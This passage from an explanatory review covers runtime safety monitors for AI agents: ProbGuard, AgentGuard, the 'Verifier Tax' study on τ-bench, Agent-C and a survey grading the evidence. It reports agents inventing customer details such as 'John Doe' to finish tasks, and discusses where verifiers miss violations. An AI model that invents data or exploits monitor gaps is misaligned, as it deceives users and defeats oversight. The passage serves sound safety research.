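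ProbGuard has not been tested on virtual assistants or web agents, and some of the predicates it would need for them are hard to check. A sensor can detect whether a burner is on, but a program has to interpret a conversation to decide whether a user has approved a deletion, and it will sometimes be wrong.

If two programs each miss 5% of messages with private data, both will miss the same message only 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent. If they tend to miss the same messages, the figure could be as high as 5%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calculates upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however such errors are related. It reports a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods on standard tests of agents that work in a computer terminal or call tools. The method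 addresses errors in the predicates, which ProbGuard's sample bounds do not cover.

### Learning while the agent works

A monitor can also update its model during use. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a program that records every tool an agent uses, along with the states before and after. It uses these records to update the transition counts and regularly recalculates quantities such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps to completion. If one of these quantities crosses a limit, the program can alert a person or respond automatically.

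AgentGuard uses a *Markov decision process*, which separates the agent's choices from their results. For example, a coding agent can choose to run the tests, which then pass with some probability. A standard calculation on this model gives the highest possible probability of success, assuming the agent makes the best choice at every step.

That can be very different from what the agent is likely to achieve. In the stove example, the best choice in the kitchen is to always turn off the stove, which makes the run 100% safe. The worst is to leave again and again, which is certain to exceed the limit eventually. The Markov chain's 91% lies between these extremes because it accounts for how often this robot makes each choice, which matters more for predicting a violation than the best the robot could do.

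Continual learning should help when the agent or its surroundings change, but estimates based on plain counts adjust slowly. Suppose AgentGuard has observed 1,000 steps of a robot that leaves the kitchen in 10% of them, and an update raises the rate to 30%. After 100 more steps, the combined estimate is only 11.8%. Koohestani suggests learning methods designed for changing conditions, which could give more weight to recent data. A new agent also has no record, so its first runs get the least protection.

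Koohestani demonstrates the approach on RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. A developer still has to define the states by hand, such as "collecting information" or "trying to fix the bug". A very high expected number of steps could mean that the agent is stuck in a loop. The work is a proof of concept and does not measure how many failures the monitor predicts or prevents.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

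Even an accurate monitor may not lead to a good result, because the agent still has to find a safe way to finish. Most of the halted runs in the household test achieved nothing, which suggests this problem. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) studied it directly in τ-bench, where agents handle requests from airline and shop customers under a written policy.

The experiments used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with 2,970 runs in total. In one design, the agent acted without a check. In another, a copy of the same model first compared each action with the policy. If this verifier rejected an action, the agent received the reason and could try again, up to three times.

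The figure of 94% comes from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. The table compares the share of tasks completed with the share completed without a violation:

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
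| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Dantas and colleagues summarize this finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely. The table does not support that summary, because SSR was close to zero without a verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with one. The study shows that the verifier failed to make these agents both safe and useful, but not that it made them worse.

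Much of the problem came from invented customer details. In one run without a verifier, the simulated customer hesitated to share personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, and the shop's system accepted it. The agent then completed the task without ever checking who the customer was. This agent had no verifier blocking it, so agents don't invent details only to get around one.

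If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the software let the third one through, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs. The verifier must therefore have missed most of the violations in completed tasks. A high blocking rate, such as the 94% here, gives little assurance about the kinds of violation that a verifier does not recognize.

Rejection sometimes worked as intended. When one agent tried to change a flight without checking the customer's identity, the verifier stopped it. The agent then asked for the missing details and completed the task safely. But Sah and colleagues report that agents usually failed to find an acceptable alternative. The process also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues mainly use *verifier tax* to mean this extra token use, while Dantas and colleagues use it for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks safely.

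Sah and colleagues propose preventing invented details by having ordinary software check whether every customer or order number has appeared earlier in the session. The check would not depend on a language model's judgment, but they have not tested it.

Another approach guides the agent to a permitted action instead of rejecting a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which checks the rules while the model writes its next action and steers it toward one that complies. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. GPT-5 is much stronger than the two models in the verifier study, which may account for part of the difference. Still, these results are evidence that enforcing rules doesn't always reduce an agent's usefulness.

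Dantas and colleagues suggest that a probabilistic monitor avoids the verifier tax because it warns a person and lets the agent continue. ProbGuard can work that way, but its household test had no person in the loop. In that test, both halting and re-prompting the agent reduced task completion.

### How the 2026 survey grades the evidence

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate their trust in a body of evidence as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. A claim loses one level for each serious weakness, such as conflicting results, a test setting unlike real use, or support from only one study.

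Seven of the nine claims received the lowest rating, Very Low, including those about ProbGuard's warning times, full compliance through runtime rules, and the verifier tax. The rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one, though the method may still have an effect. ProbGuard could work better or worse than its household results suggest, so the 65% reduction in unsafe behavior is not a reliable estimate for other kitchens, models or sets of tasks.

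No claim received a High rating, and only two received a Moderate rating. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety test with 2,000 cases. The other is that language models usually produce grammatically correct formulas when they translate instructions into temporal logic, though the formulas may still have the wrong meaning.

Dantas and colleagues start every claim at High, which is more lenient than GRADE's usual starting point of Low for observational studies. They do so because benchmark tests are more controlled. They suggest that readers who prefer the stricter starting point lower every rating above Very Low by one level.

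One person selected the survey's studies. When the team repeated the search in September 2026, it found only 13 of the original 38 studies, along with ten eligible ones that the first search had missed, including AgentGuard. The missing studies could change some of the survey's ratings, but AgentGuard would add little evidence on prediction because it reports no measured safety results.
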